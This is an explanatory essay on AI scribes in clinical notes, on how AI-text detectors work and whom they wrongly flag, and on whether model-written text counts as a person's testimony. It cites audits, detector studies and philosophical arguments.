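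The same audit shows how much an error rate depends on the standard for counting errors. For 115 of the notes, the team gave one of the models a looser standard, telling it to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with a reported error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless both vendors used the same standard.

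The scribes in the audit also had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital system could have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the headline rate to 24.8%. A patient record would not have prevented the worst cases. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

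### What a signature commits the clinician to

Kuhn writes that clinicians remain responsible for the content of the notes they sign, including notes that an AI scribe drafted. If a signed note records clear lungs, the next doctor will assume that someone listened to them, and if nobody did, the clinician who signed has to answer for it. Billing staff and courts also rely on the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford's emergency department, notes drafted with a scribe include a section documenting that the patient knew about the tool and that the clinician reviewed the draft.

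It is less settled whether clinicians should be solely liable for software errors. Topaz and colleagues note that the Royal Australian College of Surgeons has asked for changes to civil liability rules. They add that most scribes in the United States operate without specific oversight from the Food and Drug Administration, often because they count as administrative tools rather than medical devices. This makes the clinician's review more important, because regulators may not have tested the product's accuracy.

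In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that each physician changed in their drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If a hospital ran its notes through an AI text detector, the detector might label one doctor's notes as AI and another's as largely human, but neither result would show whether anyone had listened to the patient's lungs.

Knowing that a person wrote a note would not be reassuring either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 54 to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated from earlier ones. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home care in which nurses never documented about half of the problems they had discussed with patients. Fox and colleagues also report that one scribe vendor compared its AI notes with physicians' own notes of the same visits and found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. Doctors' own notes clearly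 contain errors, but the vendor had an interest in the result, and 20% seems high for notes that doctors wrote themselves, so its reviewers may have used a strict standard.

Knowing that an AI scribe drafted a note helps the person checking it. Scribes can invent examinations in notes of telephone calls, for example, so the checker should read the examination section closely. The hospital can find out from its own system whether a scribe was used, without guessing from the prose. Otherwise, it mainly needs to know whether a named clinician who was present has checked the note. Some laws exempt AI-drafted text from labelling on a similar condition.

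Trainees are an exception, because a medical student's note also shows a supervisor how the student reasons. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, recommends following trainees over several years in programmes with and without AI scribes to see whether the tools affect how they learn.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Human review can remove many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, whereas to catch an omission the reviewer has to remember what is missing.

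In the Davis pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. They may have been careless, or the drafts may have been good, since most of the rated drafts had no errors. Finding out would require comparing the signed notes with the recordings, which the pilot did not do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Ekstrom calls its effect on doctors who review AI-drafted notes "an open empirical question", so the closest evidence comes from other medical tasks. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion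 was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

A doctor reviewing a note has an advantage over those radiologists because she was in the room and may remember that she never examined the patient. The advantage shrinks if she leaves her notes until the evening. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose AI scribe rarely makes a serious mistake.

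Rare mistakes may be harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an older study of software that advises doctors on prescriptions, warns that people become worse at spotting a system's failures as it becomes more accurate. Some participants accepted bad advice even after opening the information that contradicted it. Training and prompts to verify had done little to help.

More accurate AI scribes could therefore put more errors into the record if doctors check their drafts less carefully. Suppose a GP signs 25 AI-drafted notes a day and 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot. That is about 1.3 such drafts a day. If she catches nine in ten, she misses one about every seven or eight working days. Now suppose a new version makes half as many serious errors, but she relaxes and catches only seven in ten. She then misses one about every five working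 days. These catch rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own to know whether an upgrade had made patients safer.

Specialists in Meijer and de Jong's department tend to skim junior doctors' notes before signing them. Meijer and de Jong concluded that skimming AI drafts was unsafe, and they now think a clinician has to read every line. In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The Nabla group at UCLA spent less than that on a whole note, although many of their notes did not involve the scribe. Careful reading could therefore take up much of the time the tool saves. Topaz and colleagues also worry that hospitals will expect doctors to see more patients because of the promised savings, which would leave even less time for review.

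Software that compares the note with the recording might take over some of the checking, provided the hospital has kept the recording.

Clinicians do not accept everything a model drafts. Many health systems also use AI to suggest replies to patients' online messages. At one in New York, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Researchers at Dartmouth College used 146,000 patient-doctor conversations to compare AI replies with what physicians would write. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. A draft that is good except for one wrong dose is more dangerous than an obviously poor one, which a clinician can discard.

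### Consent and disclosure

Patients first have to decide whether they want a machine to listen. Cardiologists in Amsterdam ask whether it is all right for "the computer to listen in so I don't have to type". Most people agree, and UCLA Health says fewer than 10% of patients in its trial declined. But the answer depends on how much the doctor explains. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation and 55.3% after one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would censor themselves with an AI scribe in the room, which could leave the doctor with less information.

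Only 63% of the scribe users in the British survey routinely asked for consent. One GP who did not ask called the tool "just a scribing tool" and saw no difference from dictating referral letters into a Dictaphone. But a scribe records the patient and anyone else in the room, not just the doctor dictating after the patient has left. Kuhn points out that notes can contain personal details about relatives who never agreed to it.

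*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 test of whether patients care who writes the replies to their messages. The participants were 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. They read replies to three imaginary messages about a refill request, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, and physicians had checked and slightly changed the AI versions. The researchers randomly labeled replies as written by a human, written by AI, or not at all, so some labels were false.

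Participants were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI replies and 75.6% of the human ones, and the AI replies also made them feel more cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain the preference. Satisfaction was lowest when replies were labeled as AI-written, at 78.0%, compared with 82.0% with a human label and 81.0% with no label. The researchers found no sign that the effects of authorship and labeling depended on each other, or that the label mattered more when the news was serious.

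Telling patients that AI had written a message lowered their satisfaction only slightly. But the panel was older and better educated than those who did not respond, and no one on it was waiting for a real scan result. The experiment also gives little evidence about accuracy, since physicians had already checked the AI replies. A patient who likes a long, kind message cannot easily tell whether its medical advice is right.

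In a follow-up survey, participants ranked five ways of disclosing the AI's role. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording would have been misleading for the AI replies in the experiment, because the model wrote them and the physicians made only small changes. It would be fair for a message that Dr. T. wrote and a model tidied. UCLA Health gave a more exact disclosure in its press release about its scribe trial, stating that Claude helped to draft the release and that the study's authors and the communications staff reviewed and edited it.

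## How detectors work and whom they wrongly flag

A hospital can look up which notes its AI scribe drafted, but an editor who receives a manuscript from a stranger has only the text and whatever the author says about it. The makers of AI text detectors promise to identify AI writing from the text alone. In a well-known 2023 test, detectors wrongly flagged most essays by people writing English as a second language, which gave the tools a reputation for discrimination. The best detectors of 2026 almost never flag human-written English in tests. Their correct flags may still fall mostly on second-language writers, because these writers have the most reason to ask a model for help.

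### How a detector arrives at a score

Every detector turns a text into a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ in what the score measures.

The oldest method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "the ambulance took her to the", the word "hospital" gets a high probability and "circus" almost none. A detector can run a model over a finished text and record the probability of each word, given the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity:

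perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word and n is the number of words. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word is instead an odd choice with a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to about 11.3. Models mostly pick words to which they assign a high probability, so their texts tend to have low perplexity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared three commercial detectors in June 2026. It explains that one of them, GPTZero, combines perplexity with burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text.

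Human writing is unusually predictable to a language model if it was in the model's training data, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch points out in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may be why a detector labeled a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as AI-written with 98.7% confidence.

Some detectors compare probabilities instead of using them directly. Binoculars, a free public detector, scores a text with two language models and compares the results. This partly cancels the effect of the topic, since an essay on medieval drainage, for example, contains surprising words whoever wrote it.

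Other detectors, such as Pangram, are trained classifiers. Developers train a neural network on many texts of known origin to tell human writing from AI writing. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the detector mislabels and train it on those, which lowers the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly labeled as AI-written).

Since this year, an editor can also ask a leading chatbot model. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same instructions: read one document, list and quote the telling features, and estimate how much of the prose and the ideas came from AI. Average accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376. An editor can check the reasons a model gives, although they can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text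 as proof that the text predated language models. When it did so with AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

Detector scores are easy to misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". The number might be the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank against a reference collection, or a rescaled raw score. Most people would read it as the probability that the student used AI. No detector can calculate that probability from the text alone, because it also depends on how many students use AI.

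### How often a flag is wrong

Even with the same error rates, a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong when fewer of the texts it checks are AI-written. Suppose a school runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 2% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 180 of those 200 and 98 of the 9,800 human essays, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. If 30% are AI-written, the same detector flags 2,700 of those 3,000 and 70 of the 7,000 human essays, so about 2.5% of its flags are wrong.

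| Essays that are AI-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 30% | 1% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 180 | about 1 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 2,700 | fewer than 1 | 0.03% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *a* is the share of essays that are AI-written, *d* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the false positive rate, then

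P(AI-written | flagged) = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

With a false positive rate of 1%, a teacher needs a good estimate of *a* to judge how likely a flag is to be correct. With a rate of 0.01%, a flag is more than 99% likely to be correct in both schools, so the teacher hardly needs to know *a*.

If each essay has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who submits 40 essays over a degree without ever using AI has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. At 0.01% per essay, the chance is 0.4%. But false flags are not independent. A student whose style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly while most classmates never are, and a low average false-flag rate can hide this.

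### Non-native writers, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. Schnell reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

Predictable wording explains much of this. Someone writing in a second language may call an exam "very difficult" where a native speaker might call it "fiendish", and the first phrase is more predictable to a language model. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others, meaning their text was more predictable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the essays, perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, so detectors were less likely to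 flag the essays after AI had edited them.

Even then, the result did not hold for every detector. Schnell compares it with a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. These distinguished human essays from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. The plagiarism-software company Turnitin also tested its detector in 2023 and reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum, though Turnitin had an obvious interest in that result.

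*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 systematic review about medical students, still reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. That ratio applies to the detectors in those experiments and may not hold for the ones a medical school buys today.

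Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested newer detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. With the threshold at the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. A free detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, wrongly flagged 95% of them. Pangram's false negative rate, the share of AI passages it failed to flag, was 1.3 to 2.7%, depending on the model that wrote them, and Originality.ai's was 2.7 to 37.3%.

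Jabarian and Imas also proposed that institutions choose between detectors by setting a policy cap, the highest false positive rate the institution will accept. Each detector has its own scale, so a score of 0.7 from one does not mean the same as 0.7 from another. An institution with a cap of 0.5% would run each detector on texts it knows humans wrote, set each threshold so that the detector flags no more than 0.5% of them, and compare how many AI texts each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing many more AI texts as a result.

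An institution that caps a detector's false positive rate has to state how many false accusations it will accept. With a cap of 0.5%, a school that receives 10,000 human-written essays accepts up to 50. The detector also has to be tested on enough human-written passages to show whether it meets the cap. In a test with 1,992 such passages, one wrong flag is a rate of about 0.05%, so the test cannot confirm a rate of 0.01%.

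A cap on the average false positive rate also doesn't protect a minority. If one in twenty students is writing in a second language, a detector could wrongly flag 10% of their essays, and no one else's, and still meet a 0.5% cap. A school worried about these students would need a separate cap for them, tested on their own writing. Jabarian and Imas's human passages aren't suited to that test, since half came from old novels and the rest were mostly news, blogs, reviews and résumés.

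Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied second-language writers using 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English and employs one of the researchers. Each pair consisted of a non-native speaker's manuscript before and after a native speaker edited it. About three-quarters of the pairs dated from 2018 to 2022, when any flag was almost certainly false. On the unedited manuscripts from those years, the false positive rates of 13 public detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a detector that uses only how high each word ranks among a model's predictions.

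Editing changed the two detectors' results in opposite directions. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the probability of a text with that of alternative wordings, flagged 25.2% of the manuscripts before editing and 31.6% after. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 16.7% before and 7.6% after. A researcher who pays for a human editor would therefore be more likely to be flagged by Fast-DetectGPT and less likely to be flagged by MAGE, although the ideas and the author stayed the same.

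Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or any other leading commercial detector. They put all the scores on one scale and applied a single threshold, so a rate of 100% may mean only that the threshold was wrong for that detector. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers fared worse. It does show that an institution that downloads a free detector and relies on the default settings could accuse nearly everyone.

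Other groups may face a higher risk too. In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers were twice as likely to say so as white or Latino ones. Chambers and Kelley (2026) cite this survey in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, which investigates a common complaint among autistic people that their writing gets mistaken for a machine's. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to spot text from its model GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

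The gap is statistically significant but small, and predictability does not seem to explain it, since the two groups of posts had about the same perplexity. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and they think a cleaner comparison might show a larger gap. AI may also have written some of the posts. The detector is too old for a university to learn much from it about current products. It is also hard to test consistently. Park and colleagues appear to have used the same detector, and it flagged 93.1% of their manuscripts. Academic manuscripts differ from Reddit posts, but a difference that large probably has as much to do with how each team set up the software as with the kind of text.

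The newest figures are far lower. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English documents that they could trust to be human-written, drawn from public collections that include student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-written, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One member of the team works for Pangram, but independent tests of an earlier version gave similar results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that it flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in PNAS before ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's test, neither it nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 passages by established writers, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

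The false positive rate of the best systems on English text is probably well below 0.1%. Finding no wrong flags in 9,687 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. The result does not carry over to other languages, because Desai and colleagues left out all non-English texts, suspecting that some had been machine-translated. It also may not hold for learners sitting an exam, because the texts were by published scientists and well-known bloggers. The 2023 experiment needs to be repeated with this year's detectors and new essays by language learners.

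Even rare false flags do damage when the writer cannot rebut them. NPR reports that the ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a prospective client a writing sample and heard back that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that the flags were not the deciding factor, but McGraw thinks they lost her the job. She has since given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping her writing will look human.

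### Which AI texts get through

A detector that flags fewer human texts by mistake will also miss more AI texts. To test detectors on scientific writing, Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 PNAS abstracts from 2009 to 2018 and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each one to its key points, then write a new abstract from them. Binoculars and three other free detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Binoculars hardly ever flagged human writing in the Wordvice manuscripts, but a detector with so few false positives may also flag very little AI writing.

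Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. If two researchers had their abstracts rewritten in the same way, the one who used GPT-5 would very probably be flagged, while the one who used Muse-Glimmer probably would not. Pangram also missed a larger share of the rewrites in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%).

To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught rewrites by the next one, but they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also missed rewrites by an older model, catching at most 0.2% of those by GPT-4.

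A publisher could run a separate detector for each of the 23 versions and flag an abstract if any detector gives a positive result. This caught nearly all the rewrites, but each detector added its own false flags, and together they flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. The publisher has to choose between wrongly flagging more honest authors and letting more rewrites reach readers undetected.

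At the end of September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, and its successor may do better. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts in their collection. But their collection covered many kinds of writing, while the ideas in Nakajima and Mizuno's texts were human, which makes detection harder.

In Epoch AI's test, the detectors' miss rate also depended heavily on the task. When the models wrote from a short, plain request, the three detectors missed at most two of 297 passages. In a harder condition they missed 10 to 18% of passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. People who try to avoid detection often succeed, so detectors disproportionately flag people who were not trying to hide anything.

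### Edited text

Detectors have most trouble with text that a person wrote and a model revised, partly because institutions disagree about how to classify it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took published abstracts from four fields and had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each. The first improved the prose using only the abstract, the second did so using the full article as well, and the third was a fresh abstract written from the article alone. The results for 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were certainly written by people, were as follows.

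| Version | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini improved the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini improved the abstract with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Karr and colleagues call the flags in the second row a false positive risk, since the researcher had the ideas and wrote the first draft. A journal that bans AI wording would say of the same 306 abstracts that the detector caught 64.4% of violations and missed 35.6%. The detector correctly spotted a model's wording in the abstracts it flagged, and the institution's rule determines whether those flags are mistakes. Gemini's instructions were to improve the prose and make at least some changes, not just fix grammar, so these rates may be too high for someone who accepts a few corrections.

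Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of those authors used AI. Since Pangram flagged no abstracts from a decade earlier in any of the fields, most of the flags probably reflect real AI use.

The choice of chatbot can affect a detector's score as much as the amount of help the chatbot gives. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) had two models polish human-written abstracts. GPTZero gave an average AI score of 55.5% to those polished by Gemini 2.0 Pro and 19.8% to those polished by ChatGPT o1. An author choosing a chatbot to tidy a paragraph would have no way of knowing about this difference.

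Schnell argues that nobody can judge a detector's accuracy before deciding what counts as "AI-written". His own article would count under some definitions but not others, because GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and produced parts of early drafts, and he then rewrote most sections and corrected the mathematics.

An accusation also needs more evidence than a detector's flag. Schnell lays out the steps from a flag to a punishment: the text resembles AI writing, so a model probably produced it, so this student used a model, so this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. A detector can help with the first two, but the student may have pasted in a co-author's passage without using a model, or may have used one with permission.

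### The limit on detection

Mathematics puts a floor under the error rate of any detector, however clever. Imagine that every essay is in one of three styles, and that people and models use them in these proportions:

| Style | Human essays | AI essays | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Ornate | 30% | 10% | 10% |

If half of all essays are AI-written, the best a detector can do is to pick the likelier source for each style. It should call plain essays AI and the rest human. It then wrongly flags 20% of the human essays and misses 40% of the AI ones, for an average error of 30%. That is half of the last column's total of 60%, which measures how far the two kinds of writing overlap. The rest, 40%, is called the total variation distance, or TV, and the rule is

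lowest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

If people and models never produced the same text, TV would be 1 and a perfect detector would be possible. If they wrote in exactly the same way, TV would be 0 and no detector could do better than random guessing. In the example, all the false flags fall on people who write plainly. Much the same happened to the TOEFL essays in 2023.

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, concludes from this formula that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. Developers train language models to predict human text, so as training improves, TV should shrink towards zero and no detector should do better than chance. This follows if AI writing converges on human writing, but there is little sign so far that it has. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, and it was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic,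 Google and OpenAI. If the models all wrote the way people do, nobody could tell them apart. Detection has become easier as models have improved, at least when models do the detecting.

Schnell adds that the formula applies to a particular amount of evidence. A longer text can contain more evidence. Suppose each of ten paragraphs is three times as likely to come from a model as from a person. If the paragraphs were independent, the whole text would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely to come from a model. In practice they aren't independent, because a person who writes one paragraph plainly usually writes the others plainly too. Length therefore helps less with plain writers, whom detectors are most likely to misjudge.

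Human writing also has no single style to measure against. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language all write differently, and that models differ too. A detector can be excellent on average and poor for one of these groups. Still, an institution only needs errors to be rare enough for its purpose, and on ordinary English prose of a few hundred words, the best detectors now seem to wrongly flag very little human writing.

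### Correct flags that fall unevenly

When false flags are rare, nearly everyone flagged has used AI, but people use it at different rates and for different reasons. Suppose a university receives 1,000 personal statements, 800 from native English speakers and 200 from second-language writers. Suppose also that 10% of the native speakers and half of the second-language writers wrote their own statement and asked a chatbot to improve the English. A detector that catches 90% of these statements and flags no others would correctly flag 72 native speakers (9%) and 90 second-language writers (45%). These figures are invented, but second-language writers plausibly have more use for this kind of help, and Karr and colleagues warn that detection will burden multilingual students who use AI to translate or edit their own work.

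In 2023, the remedy for unfair flags was a better detector, but that would not help the 90, because it would catch more of them.

One possible solution is to test whether the ideas, rather than the prose, came from AI. Desai and colleagues asked their models to judge the two separately. Among texts with human ideas and AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time, and a specialised idea detector did so 93.4% of the time. An institution that objects only to AI ideas could use these judgements and ignore prose flags, and would then wrongly flag few people who only wanted help with English. But the error rates of 0.7% and 6.6% are far above those for prose, and the errors would again fall on people who had used AI for their English. It was also clear where the ideas and prose in the test texts came from, whereas a real applicant may have taken one idea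 from a chatbot along with the grammar.

Whether it is unfair for detectors to flag some groups more than others depends on whether the AI help was legitimate. TOEFL exists to measure a person's English, which it cannot do if the candidate has a model write the answers. Correctly flagging such candidates is fair, even though all of them are non-native speakers. A chemistry journal, by contrast, has to judge whether the reaction works. If its rules allow authors to polish their English with AI, rejecting a paper because Pangram detected the polishing would be wrong, even if the flag was accurate. A conference that screens submissions with a detector, as the AI conference NeurIPS did for one track in 2026, therefore has to decide which uses it permits before it can tell which flagged authors did anything wrong.

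## Writing as a person's own word

Readers often use a text to find out what a particular person thinks, and a text written by a model may not tell them that, however accurate it is. They might therefore have grounds to complain about the model even if an institution could identify every model-written text without error and confirm that every sentence was true.

The consultant's report on the scanning department could fail in this way. Suppose it lists four causes of delay, with a shortage of porters first. She observed all four, so every sentence is true. The hospital manager hires porters before doing anything else, and later asks her why she thought porters mattered most. She didn't think so, but the model had put them first and she hadn't noticed that readers would take the order as a ranking, so the manager relied on a judgement that nobody had made.

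### Why a person's word counts

Philosophers disagree about why testimony gives anyone a reason to believe it. On one view, a speaker's word is evidence of the same kind as a thermometer reading, and is worth believing if the speaker is usually right. Richard Moran has defended the other, the assurance view, on which people who tell you something also take responsibility for its truth and invite you to rely on them.

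Suppose Ben is at a party, sees Ana put on her coat at 11:20, and infers that the last train leaves soon. If he is wrong, he has no complaint against her, because she told him nothing. He would have one if she had told him that the last train left at 11:40 when it had already gone at 11:10.

If testimony is only evidence, an accurate model's statement is as good as an accurate person's. On the view that testimony is assurance, a person must vouch for the statement but need not have written it. Ana could give Ben her assurance by forwarding a message her brother wrote, as long as she meant him to rely on it.

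### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants more than vouching. The argument of *LLM-generated text is not testimony* has four steps:

1. When people read each other's words, they care mainly about the mind that produced them.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such mind behind it.
3. So the text cannot do the job in communication that human writing does.
4. So people should not share it as though someone had written it, and readers are unwise to read it when they do.

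Most of the essay defends the first step. Benson-Tilsen imagines two people who think differently but happen to publish identical texts. He argues that readers should still respond to them differently, because "text does not screen off thought". He gives three reasons.

Readers want access to the writer's thinking, which shows in the choice of words and examples and even in mistakes. If a bridge inspector writes that a bridge "sounds wrong on cold mornings" and asks a model to improve the sentence, the model might write that the bridge shows signs of thermal stress. A colleague reading the revision would get a diagnosis the inspector never made and wouldn't learn what she had noticed. Benson-Tilsen would rather read a literally false sentence from someone struggling to express something new than a smooth one that hides the struggle.

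An assertion also stakes the writer's reputation. Benson-Tilsen argues that people who assert something imply that they believe it, that they came to believe it in a way that usually leads to the truth, and that it is worth saying now. Readers keep track of who turns out to be right about what, so they might trust one friend about mathematics and another about people. Someone who posts a model's claim, then dismisses it as AI output once it proves false, is cheating by trying to keep the error off their record.

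Readers can also question an assertion later by asking for an example or the evidence behind it, which lets them find out where the claim started. In one of the essay's examples, David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that Alice is a cheat. He seems to have two witnesses, but he has only one if Carol and Bob both got their opinion from Eve. Benson-Tilsen complains that model text consists of unsourced summaries of what people generally say, which readers cannot trace this way.

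These reasons justify different rules. A person can stake her reputation on a text just by endorsing it and accepting the consequences. To answer questions about it, she has to understand it and know the grounds for its claims. She has to choose the words herself only if readers want to see how she thinks.

Benson-Tilsen argues that endorsing a model's text doesn't justify posting it. If the text contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know whether they are true. If the poster has investigated them, the poster could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is no reason to post it. But many people who have investigated a claim couldn't write about it better than a model. A nurse who has spent a year tracing infections on her ward may know exactly how they spread and still write badly, or be writing in her third language.

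### Seven texts

Bus passengers want a timetable with the right times and a company to complain to. No individual is giving their word in the timetable, so a model may as well compile it.

A product review, by contrast, reports an experience. "The handle gets too hot to hold" is useful in a kettle review because the reviewer has held it. If she never owned the kettle, the review is fake even if the handle does get hot, because a shopper who sees five such reviews will think five people found the fault. But if she did use the kettle, typed a few fragments, and had a model turn them into a paragraph, the shopper loses very little.

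The exact words matter more in a witness statement. Lawyers often draft these statements, but the witness signs them and may have to defend each line in court. If a model changes "he bumped into her" to "he struck her", the witness may face questions about an assault she never saw.

A memoir needs the author's own memories. Whether it also needs the author's own sentences depends on what the reader wants to learn. A reader who wants to know what went wrong in a politician's cabinet can accept a ghostwriter, human or AI, but one who wants to know what the politician is like needs the politician's own sentences.

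A condolence letter makes almost no claims that a reader could check. If a man asks an AI model for a few warm sentences and means them all, the letter is sincere. But his friend's widow will probably also take it as a sign that he spent time thinking about her husband, which he may not have done. Printed cards use borrowed words too, but everyone can see that they are printed, and people usually add a line by hand.

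When someone dictates a text and a model polishes it, the speaker supplies the ideas and most of the wording. The text still counts as her own word unless the polishing changes what she meant, as it did for the bridge inspector.

The last case is a text that a model wrote and a person then checked and endorsed. Suppose a heating engineer asks a model to explain why a boiler keeps failing, tests each claim on the boiler and signs the explanation. She has staked her reputation on it, and she can answer questions because she did the tests. The text shows little of how she thinks, but the boiler's owner doesn't need to know that. Readers would need to know it if she used the same method for an essay on why she lost her faith.

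### Replies to the essay

Some readers reply that the argument would apply equally to ghostwriting. One commenter under the essay accepts this, and thinks it wrong to pass off either kind of text as your own. The commenter thinks ghostwriters caused no trouble before only because they cost far more than a few lines from a model. A member of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, drew the opposite conclusion. Busy senior researchers often talk a subject through with junior ones, who then write it up, and the member saw no reason why AI help should need a warning when this does not.

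The comparison shows that borrowed wording is not wrong in itself. But the senior researcher in the example has already thought the subject through aloud, and the junior one understands it. A person can publish a model's essay even if nobody has thought the subject through or understands it.

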